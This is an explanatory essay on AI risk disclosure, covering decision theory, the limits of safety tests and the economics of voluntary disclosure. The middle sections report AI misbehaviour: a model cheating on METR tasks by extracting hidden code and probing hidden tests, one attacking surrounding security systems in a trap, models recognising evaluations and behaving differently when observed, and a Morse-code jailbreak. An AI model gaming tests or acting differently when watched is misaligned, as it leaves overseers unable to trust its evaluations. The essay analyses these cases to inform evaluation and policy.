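# Whether the Public Can Make Informed Decisions About AI Risk, and What Disclosure Can and Cannot Provide

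## What an informed decision about AI risk requires

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence systems will cause serious harm through the people who use them, their own behaviour or their effects on the economy. A handful of companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models, run most of the safety tests on them, hold most of the results and choose how much to release. Regulators, investors, workers and voters have to act on the same risk with much less information. Economists call this an information asymmetry, which means that one party to a decision knows relevant things that another does not.

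Disclosure, the release of information by the party that holds it, is the obvious way to inform decisions about AI risk. A developer can disclose to everyone, or in confidence to a named recipient such as a government agency. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" and no settled industry norms about what to publish. It also notes that experts disagree about how likely severe harm is. Disclosure therefore cannot give the public an agreed answer. At best it improves particular decisions, which differ considerably between audiences.

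### Four audiences, three kinds of risk

Misuse means that a person uses a model to cause harm, for instance to plan a cyberattack or make a weapon. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it. Job loss can happen whenever an employer finds an AI system cheaper than staff, even if the system works properly and no one intends harm.

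A regulator typically decides whether to allow or delay a particular model's release, or whether to open an investigation. Regulators can hire specialists and, where the law permits, demand documents that the public never sees. An investor decides whether to buy or sell a developer's shares and how to vote them. Misuse and loss of control affect that decision mainly through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation, so an investor thinking only of returns may ignore a danger that would harm only strangers. A worker has to choose whether to retrain, bargain for protection or refuse to work with a system, and for that choice an employer's plans matter at least as much as a model's abilities.

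Voters usually choose a policy as part of a candidate's whole platform, and one vote rarely decides an election, so they have little reason to study technical reports. A 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, cited by Bommasani and colleagues, found that 31% were worried and 17% pessimistic about generative AI, while 27% were optimistic and 11% excited. Any of those people could be well or badly informed, and feeling worried or optimistic isn't enough to decide which policy to support.

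### The basic documents

Suppose a developer suspects that its new model could help an amateur produce a dangerous virus. The developer runs a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can do something that could cause severe harm. In one design, one group attempts part of the task with the model's help and another attempts it without. The difference in the groups' performance is the model's uplift. When the developer releases the model, it publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests, safeguards and known problems.

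To interpret an uplift figure in a system card, a reader needs the developer's safety framework. This is the company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework defines capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. If the threshold is "substantial help to someone without training", the reader needs to know whether the measured uplift amounts to that and who made the judgement. Lawmakers instead use "threshold" for cut-offs in computing power or number of users that determine which companies a rule covers.

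Once a model is public, its use starts to produce evidence. An incident report records a harm or a near miss, such as an attack someone carried out with the model's help. Bommasani and colleagues favour a reporting system for such events because even perfectly designed safety policies would not prevent all harm. They also want to protect whistleblowers and independent evaluators, an approach they summarise as "trust but verify", because a developer's own account is a weak check on the developer.

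None of these documents is mainly about job loss. An accountant can read in a system card that a model handles bookkeeping well and still not know whether her firm plans to buy it.

### What counts as informed

Having the documents is not enough to make someone informed. The best-known test of useful openness comes from *Science as an open enterprise* (2012), a report on sharing research data by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who has long argued that publishing more does not by itself help people place their trust well, sat on the working group. A blog post on the society's behalf, *an intelligently open enterprise* (2012), lists the criteria: information must be accessible, intelligible, assessable and reusable.

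A system card is accessible if the reader can obtain it, and intelligible if that reader, not just a specialist, can follow it. It is assessable if the reader can judge how far to rely on it, based on who ran the test, what the test could have missed, and who gains from a good result. For a scientist, it is reusable if it is fit for further analysis. For a regulator or a worker, reusable just means usable in making a decision.

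A developer who posts a long technical file on its website meets only the first criterion. Geoffrey Boulton, who chaired the Royal Society's report, said that openness "of itself has little value" unless it meets the criteria. *An intelligently open enterprise* estimates that preparing research data properly costs between 1 and 10% of research funding, and warns that large-scale release usually fails to achieve its purpose.

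A reader could meet all four of the Royal Society's criteria and still gain nothing, because the criteria don't require the reader to have a decision to make. In decision theory, information has value to a decision-maker only if at least one possible result would change their choice. Its value is the expected loss without it minus the expected loss with it.

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to delay the release of a model that has a 10% chance of a severe flaw. The flaw would cause 100 units of harm after release. Delay would cause 5 units of harm and, for simplicity, give the developer time to find and repair any flaw. The expected harm from releasing the model without a test is 10% of 100, or 10 units, which is more than the 5 from delay, so the regulator delays.

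A test that detects 80% of flaws and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound models would reduce the expected loss from 5 to 2.85 per model. Of 1,000 such models, 100 have the flaw, and the test flags 80 of them and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 sound ones. The regulator delays the 170 flagged models, for a total loss of 850, and releases the other 830, of which 20 go wrong, for a loss of 2,000. The combined loss is 2,850, or 2.85 per model.

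| | Test detects 80% of flaws | Test detects 40% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm | 17% | 13% |
| Chance of a flaw after an alarm | 47% | 31% |
| Chance of a flaw after a clean result | 2.4% | 6.9% |
| Expected loss if released after a clean result | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| Best choice after a clean result | Release | Delay |
| Expected loss overall | 2.85 | 5 |
| Value of the test | 2.15 | 0 |

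If a test detects only 40% of flaws, a clean result is still informative, since it lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to 6.9%. But the expected loss from releasing is then 6.9, compared with 5 from delaying, so the regulator delays whatever the result and the test has no value. With these numbers, a test has to detect about 57% of flaws before it has any value.

The value of assessability can be calculated the same way. Suppose the developer reports the test result but not the detection rate, and the regulator considers 80% and 40% equally likely. The regulator must then treat the test as having a 60% detection rate, which makes it worth only 0.25. If the developer had also disclosed the detection rate, the test would have been worth 2.15 at 80% and nothing at 40%, or about 1.08 on average. Including the detection rate therefore makes the disclosure roughly four times as valuable.

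The same page can be worth different amounts to different readers. A regulator who puts the chance of a flaw at 2% rather than 10% would release by default, since the expected loss is only 2. Even the 40% test is worth about 0.27 to this regulator, because an alarm raises the chance of a flaw to 7.5%, which is enough to change the decision from release to delay. The same test is worth nothing to the regulator who starts at 10%, because that regulator would delay anyway.

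In real decisions, nobody knows the starting probability, and a severe flaw and a delay harm different people. The detection rates are also doubtful. Bommasani and colleagues describe a lack of rigorous science behind AI evaluation, so a regulator usually can't expect a figure as firm as 80%.

### From information to a change in behaviour

Unlike the regulator in the example, who can act alone, investors, workers and voters can mostly reduce a risk only if the developer or the government reacts to their choices. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied eighteen disclosure policies, fifteen American and three international, and described an "action cycle". The law requires a company to publish information, and users consider it when deciding what to buy, where to work or what to invest in. The company then notices that their choices have changed and alters its products or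 practices. The cycle can fail at any of these steps.

Fung and colleagues use the example of a nutrition label on cookies to show how disclosure can fail. The label works only if shoppers' diets improve. If shoppers keep choosing by price and taste, it has no effect. If they switch to cookies with less fat and sugar but eat so many more that the benefit disappears, the label has an effect but does not work. In Fung and colleagues' account, users take up information that helps with something they already want, reaches them when and where they make decisions, and is understandable to them. Companies respond when users' reactions hurt or help the companies and the companies can tell what users are reacting to.

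Fung and colleagues treat restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County as a model of successful disclosure. Since 1998, restaurants there have had to display the letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection in the window, so diners see it when choosing where to eat. Research that Fung and colleagues summarise found that, where posting was mandatory, revenue rose 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell 1% at those with a C, while hygiene scores improved by about 5%.

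They also credited the grades with reducing hospital admissions for foodborne illness, but later work has cast doubt on that claim. It rested largely on a 2003 study by the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, which estimated a 20% drop. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before Los Angeles introduced grades, so admissions were due to fall anyway. The original method also produced the same "effect" in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result when using California as a whole for comparison, but found that the decline was not significant when compared with the rest of Southern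 California.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, and another experiment is consistent with those findings. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the City of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. An explicit warning cut them by a further 9% and made a restaurant less likely to earn a second warning. So diners and restaurants seem to react to each other. A drop in illness is unproven, although supporters cited the illness figure in 61% of the debates over adopting grades that Ho and colleagues identified.

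Pollution reporting in the United States largely failed to inform the public, though it did influence companies. A 1986 law requires American factories to report how much of each toxic chemical they release. Some large companies promptly promised cuts of as much as 90%, and reported pollution fell substantially over the next decade. Yet few home buyers, job seekers or investors used the figures. Journalists ranked danger by pounds of chemical released, although toxicity and exposure matter more, and some companies achieved "paper reductions" by changing how they estimated their releases. The keenest users were members of Congress and federal regulators, some of whom had wanted stricter rules for years. Fung and colleagues rate the policy moderately effective, but companies acted because they feared regulation and damage to their reputations.

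A law on plant closures failed more clearly. It requires large employers to give sixty days' notice of a closure or mass layoff, but by then they have already made the decision. Fung and colleagues found few documented cases of an employer changing course after giving notice, and found that the law did little to help workers look for new jobs.

### The same lessons applied to AI

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including greater openness about safety tests, and senators were discussing a "nutritional label" for AI. Mary Graham argued in response, in *Disclosure Dilemmas* (2023), that disclosure is no quick fix. Companies may publish information that people cannot understand or use. Consumers may have no real alternative to switch to, or no time to look for one. Even if they switch, the companies may be unable or unwilling to lower the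 risk.

Her main evidence is the history of financial reporting. The American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 did not at first require standardised accounts, and they left out railroads and banks. Felix Frankfurter, then an adviser to President Roosevelt, called the requirement "a modest first installment". Investors pressed for more, accountants and auditors gained a stake in the system, and Congress strengthened it after successive crises. Fung and colleagues count it among the successes, but investors still did not foresee the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001, nearly seventy years after the first law.

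Graham concludes that a disclosure rule can take years or decades to make products safer, and she urges regulators to monitor, update and enforce their AI rules from the start. A delay that long is a problem for a technology she describes as advancing rapidly. Her conclusion also suggests judging an early law such as California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, more by whether the information improves and people come to use it than by its first-year results. Some legal scholars, however, hold that mandated disclosure fails its readers almost everywhere.

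Existing rules on training data show how a disclosure can fail to inform the decision it is meant to support. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to state, among other things, whether their training data include personal information. A person who wants to know whether a developer used her data needs to be able to look up a particular document, which the law does not require developers to allow. Shen and colleagues call this a specification gap. They also find an enforcement gap, because outsiders can hardly verify developers' statements from the finished model, and a gap between what developers disclose and any change in what they do.

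Disclosure to individual customers is poorly suited to the risks of misuse and loss of control. Fung, Graham and colleagues argue in the policy brief *Transparency Policies* (2007) that disclosure suits a problem only when it is acceptable for some people to end up safer than others. Their counterexample is leaded petrol, which Congress banned rather than labelled because lead harms children whose parents never bought the fuel. A dangerous AI model poses a similar problem, since a customer who avoids it is no safer from a stranger who uses it to build a weapon. Information about these risks therefore has to reach people who can decide on behalf of everybody, which in practice means regulators and the voters their governments answer to.

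## What safety tests can and cannot establish

Some of what regulators and voters most want to know about AI risk is unknown to everyone, including the developers. No developer knows the probability that a particular model will lead to a deadly epidemic or a citywide blackout. Developers have test results, and it takes a series of inferences to get from a test result to a statement about risk.

A developer might test hacking ability by giving its model instructions, software tools and a set of practice targets, and find that the model breaks into 60% of them. The developer infers from this score that the model has the capability to find and exploit security flaws. It then estimates how much that capability would help in a threat scenario, such as an untrained criminal trying to shut down a hospital's computers. Finally, it makes a risk claim, perhaps that the model is safe to release with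 certain safeguards. An error at any step carries through to the risk claim.

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) judged in the *Singapore Consensus* that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". This statement of research priorities drew on more than 100 conference participants from 11 countries. The judgement is more than a year old, but the 2026 results give little reason to withdraw it.

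### The set-up behind a score

A language model on its own only produces text. It can do other things only through a harness, the software that gives it instructions, passes its commands to other programs and controls what information it retains. Testers also decide how long the model can run and how much computing power it can use.

These choices can matter more than the model's own settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, all of which humans can solve. It doesn't test for anything dangerous, but it shows the effect of a harness unusually clearly. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it left Astra to rely on notes that it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own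 features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it acts. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra beat its best score in the Standard harness by 34 points. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

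ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the adapter to show what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The second kind of test is usually more relevant to evaluating dangerous capabilities, because an attacker will use whatever set-up works best. Readers need to know which harness produced a score, and many were not told. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison put Astra's 99.9% with the adapter next to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. TNW had made the same mistake itself. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

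Time limits have a similar effect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's Opus 5 came close to the company's Mythos 5 on two hacking tests. He adds that Opus 5 started strongly with a two-hour limit but fell behind at six hours. A tester who stopped after two hours would have underestimated the gap.

A weak set-up tends to make a test miss dangerous abilities, which is called a false negative. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that if outside testers can use only the commercial version of a model, its safeguards may refuse their requests and hide what it can do. Testers also can't adapt their tests or fix faulty ones if they have too little time. Two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers can also overestimate a danger,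 which is called a false positive, when they lack the time or background information to check a surprising result.

Testers also can't try every way of asking a model for something. Song and colleagues mention a model that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release. So a regulator can rarely get a firm detection rate for a real test, because nobody can calculate the percentage of dangerous abilities it catches without knowing how many it misses.

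### From a score to a capability

Even with a good set-up, a test may not measure the ability people think it measures. Song and colleagues find that existing tests are often weak in three respects. A test lacks internal validity if the score reflects test-taking tricks instead of real ability, external validity if the result doesn't carry over to real use, and construct validity if it doesn't capture the concept it is meant to measure. Construct validity is a particular problem for abstract concepts such as deception.

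Memorisation is the simplest threat to internal validity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Because a model may have seen known flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two unreported flaws during the test, which is hard to explain by memorisation.

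Cheating is harder to correct for, as METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It is not how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would decide its score.

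| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of the three methods is clearly right. Scoring a cheated task as a failure may understate Sol's ability, because Sol might have completed the task honestly if it had tried. Scoring it as a success credits Sol with solving a problem it bypassed. Leaving out the cheated attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 for the same person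 in boots.

METR did not consider any of the numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and development, based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but the test METR set out to run contributed little to it.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It matters most for tests of how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good test results are weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

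Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 finding by researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, who gave models the same tasks but varied who the models believed they were talking to. Models gave more cautious answers and reasoned at greater length when they believed they were talking to employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average, so they don't show that safety tests in general are misleading. But company employees run many of those tests, and the bias could easily go unnoticed. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said this is no longer visible in newer models.

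Anthropic reported something similar about Claude Opus 4.6, in a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model mentioned being in a test less often than its predecessor had, but further analysis suggested that it could often recognise tests without saying so. Counting such remarks is therefore a poor way to measure how often a model recognises tests.

A perfect result on a safety test is hard to interpret when the model may have recognised the test. OpenAI set a trap by giving models a very difficult hacking task and the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have recognised the trap. METR likewise said that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less than Sol. It found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat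 reassuring because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse misbehaviour.

Experts disagree about the remedy. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it has not detected that it is being observed. Steinhardt objected that sampling real use does not reveal new problems before they happen. Both points seem correct, which supports both sampling real use and testing in advance, without treating either as proof of safety.

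### From a capability to a threat scenario

The difference between a capable model and a capable user is best documented in biology. Frontier models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. An amateur using such a model to make a dangerous virus, a common fear, would also need steady hands, the right materials and the ability to notice when an experiment is going wrong.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a randomised trial in a real laboratory. The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on tasks that modelled parts of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety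 filters turned off.

Four of the 77 people with AI access completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes, the difference means very little. Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes anything from a moderate hindrance to a large improvement.

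The trial does not show that the models were dangerous. The interval includes the possibility of no effect, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

It also does not show that they were safe. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant about 12% of people finishing instead of 6.6%. There were also signs of partial help. People with AI access succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and more of them got through 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

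The result also applies to a particular scenario, in which beginners used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 was available for only about the last two weeks, and newer models have since replaced all of these. Four in ten participants with AI access never uploaded an image for the model to analyse, so more practised users might have got more help from it. Hong and colleagues warn against using their findings as an estimate of the worst case. A trial of beginners also cannot establish how much a model would help a trained team.

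### From a threat scenario to a risk claim

An uplift figure is a ratio, so it does not give an amount of harm on its own. Suppose 100 amateurs attempt an attack in a decade, each with a 1% chance of success without AI. The expected number of successes is one, and an uplift of 1.4 raises it to 1.4. If only one person makes an attempt, the same uplift raises the expected number from 0.01 to 0.014. The extra harm is a hundred times greater in the first case, and no test of the model can show how many people will try. Easy access to a capable model might also encourage more attempts, and a laboratory trial would not measure that effect.

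Safeguards complicate the claim further. The introduction to Anthropic's first Risk Report says that the report considers both the capabilities of Anthropic's systems and the measures in place to protect against catastrophic risk. OpenAI similarly announced that Astra had reached its highest level of hacking ability and that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Both can be true, but the second depends on how well the safeguards work. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses layers of monitoring in addition to the model's own refusals. The refusal rate applies only to the tricks OpenAI tested, so it doesn't establish how well Astra would resist new ones that attackers develop.

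A risk claim can also change without any change in a capability score. By September 2026 Anthropic had raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low". It said, as it had in an August Risk Report, that recent incidents during hacking tests had made it less certain. Neither label corresponds to a measured frequency, so outsiders can't easily check whether the change was large enough.

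### "Reached", "not reached" and "cannot rule out"

Developers usually summarise their tests by comparing the model with a capability threshold. "Reached" means the developer believes the evidence shows that the model has the dangerous ability. "Not reached" means the developer believes the evidence shows that the ability is absent or too weak to meet the threshold. "Cannot rule out" means the evidence is not good enough to support "not reached", so the model may or may not have the ability.

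OpenAI's position on Astra changed in less than a month. Under its framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. On August 18, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) of "preliminary evidence" that the model might do so. By September 1, it believed that Astra met the threshold.

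New evidence explains the change. In addition to running the rebuilt ExploitBench test, experts had Astra look for flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that took over the host computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control. This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it still took judgement to conclude that findings from one browser and one operating system, together with the benchmark results, met the level in the definition.

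OpenAI acted before the September evidence was available. When it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, it also tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. This was a sensible response to an uncertain result, for the same reason that it makes sense for the regulator in the earlier example to delay a model with only a 10% chance of a severe flaw. Song and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma": early precautions may prove unnecessary, but waiting for clear evidence may leave no time to act.

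Developers also say that they are "treating" a model as having reached a threshold, which describes their safeguards more than the model's ability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High, the level below Critical, in both hacking and biological and chemical risk, but says that none reach High in the ability to improve AI systems. According to a summary of Anthropic's earlier *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help with certain weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards.

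Anthropic uses both kinds of wording for chemical and biological weapons, labeling help with known weapons CB-1 and help with novel ones CB-2. It treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". That wording does not mean Anthropic found that Sonnet 5.5 had demonstrably helped people make weapons.

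A "not reached" result can also cover very different degrees of confidence. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A table listing only "CB-2: not crossed" would have left out both the uncertainty and the warning about attackers.

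The definition of a threshold can change. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic used to define CB-2 in terms of help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. A later version is about whether a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, not a change of substance, but the new wording looks harder to satisfy. Anyone comparing verdicts across the two versions therefore needs to check which definition applied.

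### What imperfect tests can still show

Developers and testers can fairly reply that almost all evidence is imperfect and doubts about a test don't make it worthless. Safety tests support some conclusions more strongly than others.

Tests are generally better at establishing that a danger exists than that it doesn't, provided the testers have checked for cheating and memorised answers. Astra broke out of a well-defended browser, which showed that it was able to. If it had failed, the testers would not have known whether it could have succeeded with a better harness.

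Comparisons under fixed conditions are also informative. Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8% on the same type of game with the same harness, which is good evidence that Astra is much better at those games. The scores do not directly measure intelligence or establish whether Astra is also better at something dangerous. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not claim that Astra matches human intelligence in general.

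Although the laboratory trial was inconclusive, it is decent evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on beginners, and weak evidence against a moderate one. Suppose that before the trial someone thought it equally likely that AI access made no difference and that it tripled a beginner's odds of finishing the core tasks. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so it would have missed one about 27% of the time. If there was no effect, it would have found no significant difference about 95% of the time, by the usual standard for statistical significance. Finding no significant difference therefore lowers the probability of a tripling from 50% to about 22%. For a doubling of the odds, the same calculation gives a fall from 50% to only about 40%.

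Different kinds of evidence can also support each other, as when METR fell back on other benchmarks and the long-term trend. That approach works best for models that fit the trend. A little over two months after METR's report on Sol, OpenAI released Astra, which ARC Prize described as a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do. An argument from the trend is weakest for such models, which are also the ones regulators would most want to know about in advance.

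## What developers choose to report

After testing a model, a developer decides which results to publish. The law requires some disclosure, but most of what the public knows about AI risk is information that developers chose to release. An influential argument in economics implies that voluntary disclosure should be enough, because customers will suspect any company that stays silent of hiding something.

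### Why silence should not last

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom considered a salesman who can conceal any of the facts about his product but can't misreport them, perhaps because buyers can check them or the law forbids false advertising.

Suppose AI companies are spread evenly across five levels of safety, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and each company can prove its own level for free. If they all stay silent, customers can only assume the average, which is 3. Companies at 4 and 5 are better than that, so they publish. Customers now know that the silent companies are at 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so the companies at 3 publish too. That leaves an average of 1.5, and the companies at 2 publish. Only the companies at 1 have nothing to gain by publishing, so customers can infer that any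 company still silent is at 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

Vague statements should not mislead customers, for the same reason. If a company claims only that its safety is "at least 2", customers can infer that it is a 2, because a company at 3 would have claimed "at least 3". Milgrom calls this "extreme skepticism", meaning that the buyer assumes the salesman withholds information only when it is very unfavourable.

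Milgrom's result holds only if communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding information. Otherwise the salesman may report only the favourable facts. Similarly, a developer that runs 50 tests can publish only the 30 most reassuring results if readers don't know how many tests it ran.

### How a company can hide a bad result

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) tried to explain why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. One explanation is that outsiders often don't know whether the managers have any information to withhold.

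Suppose that 50 of 100 AI companies have no evidence about their own safety, and the other 50 have evidence, with ten at each level from 1 to 5. The 30 companies that can prove a level of 3 or more publish their evidence. The silent companies are the 50 without evidence, whose safety averages 3, and the 20 that know they are at level 1 or 2. The average for all 70 is 2.57, so companies at levels 1 and 2 look safer if they say nothing, and customers can't distinguish them from companies that never ran a test.

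| Companies with no evidence | Safety that customers infer from silence | Companies that hide their results |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | None that gain from it |
| 10% | 1.71 | Those at 1 |
| 50% | 2.57 | Those at 1 and 2 |
| 90% | 2.94 | Those at 1 and 2 |

With these numbers, companies at 2 start publishing once fewer than about one in six companies lack evidence. A rule requiring every company to run the test, or just to say whether it had, could therefore lead companies to publish some bad results without requiring them to do so.

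Dye's assumption is realistic for AI because good tests for some dangers, such as deception, barely exist. A developer that says nothing about deception may have found a problem, or may lack a test it trusts.

### Readers who trust silence too much

Both models also assume that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender chose whether to reveal private information to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

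Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected of each other. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and how much they withheld was strongly related to those predictions. So senders seem to have withheld information because they correctly expected to benefit from it.

Credulous customers can prevent unravelling even when every company has evidence. If customers in the earlier example always rate a silent company at 2.5, companies at 1 and 2 both gain by staying silent. Their true average is 1.5, so customers overrate them by one point on average.

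Feedback can help some audiences. A business that buys AI services will notice if they keep failing, and can learn to distrust a supplier that left problems out of its sales material. Voters get very little feedback about rare disasters, since a developer can take bad risks for years without an accident. A laboratory game leaves out journalists and specialists, who may notice an omission and tell everyone else.

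However, businesses sometimes stay silent even when their results are good. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues studied Maricopa County, Arizona, which introduced restaurant hygiene grades in 2011 but, unlike Los Angeles, made posting them voluntary. Only 58% of inspections led to an online grade. Restaurants with worse results generally disclosed less often, as the theory predicts, but among restaurants with an A, the better ones disclosed less often than the worse ones.

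Bederson and colleagues attribute this partly to countersignalling, or showing confidence by not bothering to prove one's quality. A well-regarded AI company might stay silent for the same reason, so a reader who always assumed the worst would sometimes be wrong.

### What developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic record of AI companies' disclosures. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that companies can build into many products. The index scores each company out of 100 for how much it discloses about matters such as its training data, safety tests and the use of its models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025, presents the latest results.

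| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. xAI and Midjourney shared no information about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the index team. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a year, and the French company Mistral's fell from 55 to 18.

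The fall in the average score overstates the decline in transparency. According to Stanford CRFM's website for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the team made several indicators stricter in 2025. The team also added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. The earlier rise was also partly due to a change in method, because in 2024 companies could submit information they had not previously published.

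Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta did not publish a technical report for its Llama 4 model. Google published its documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

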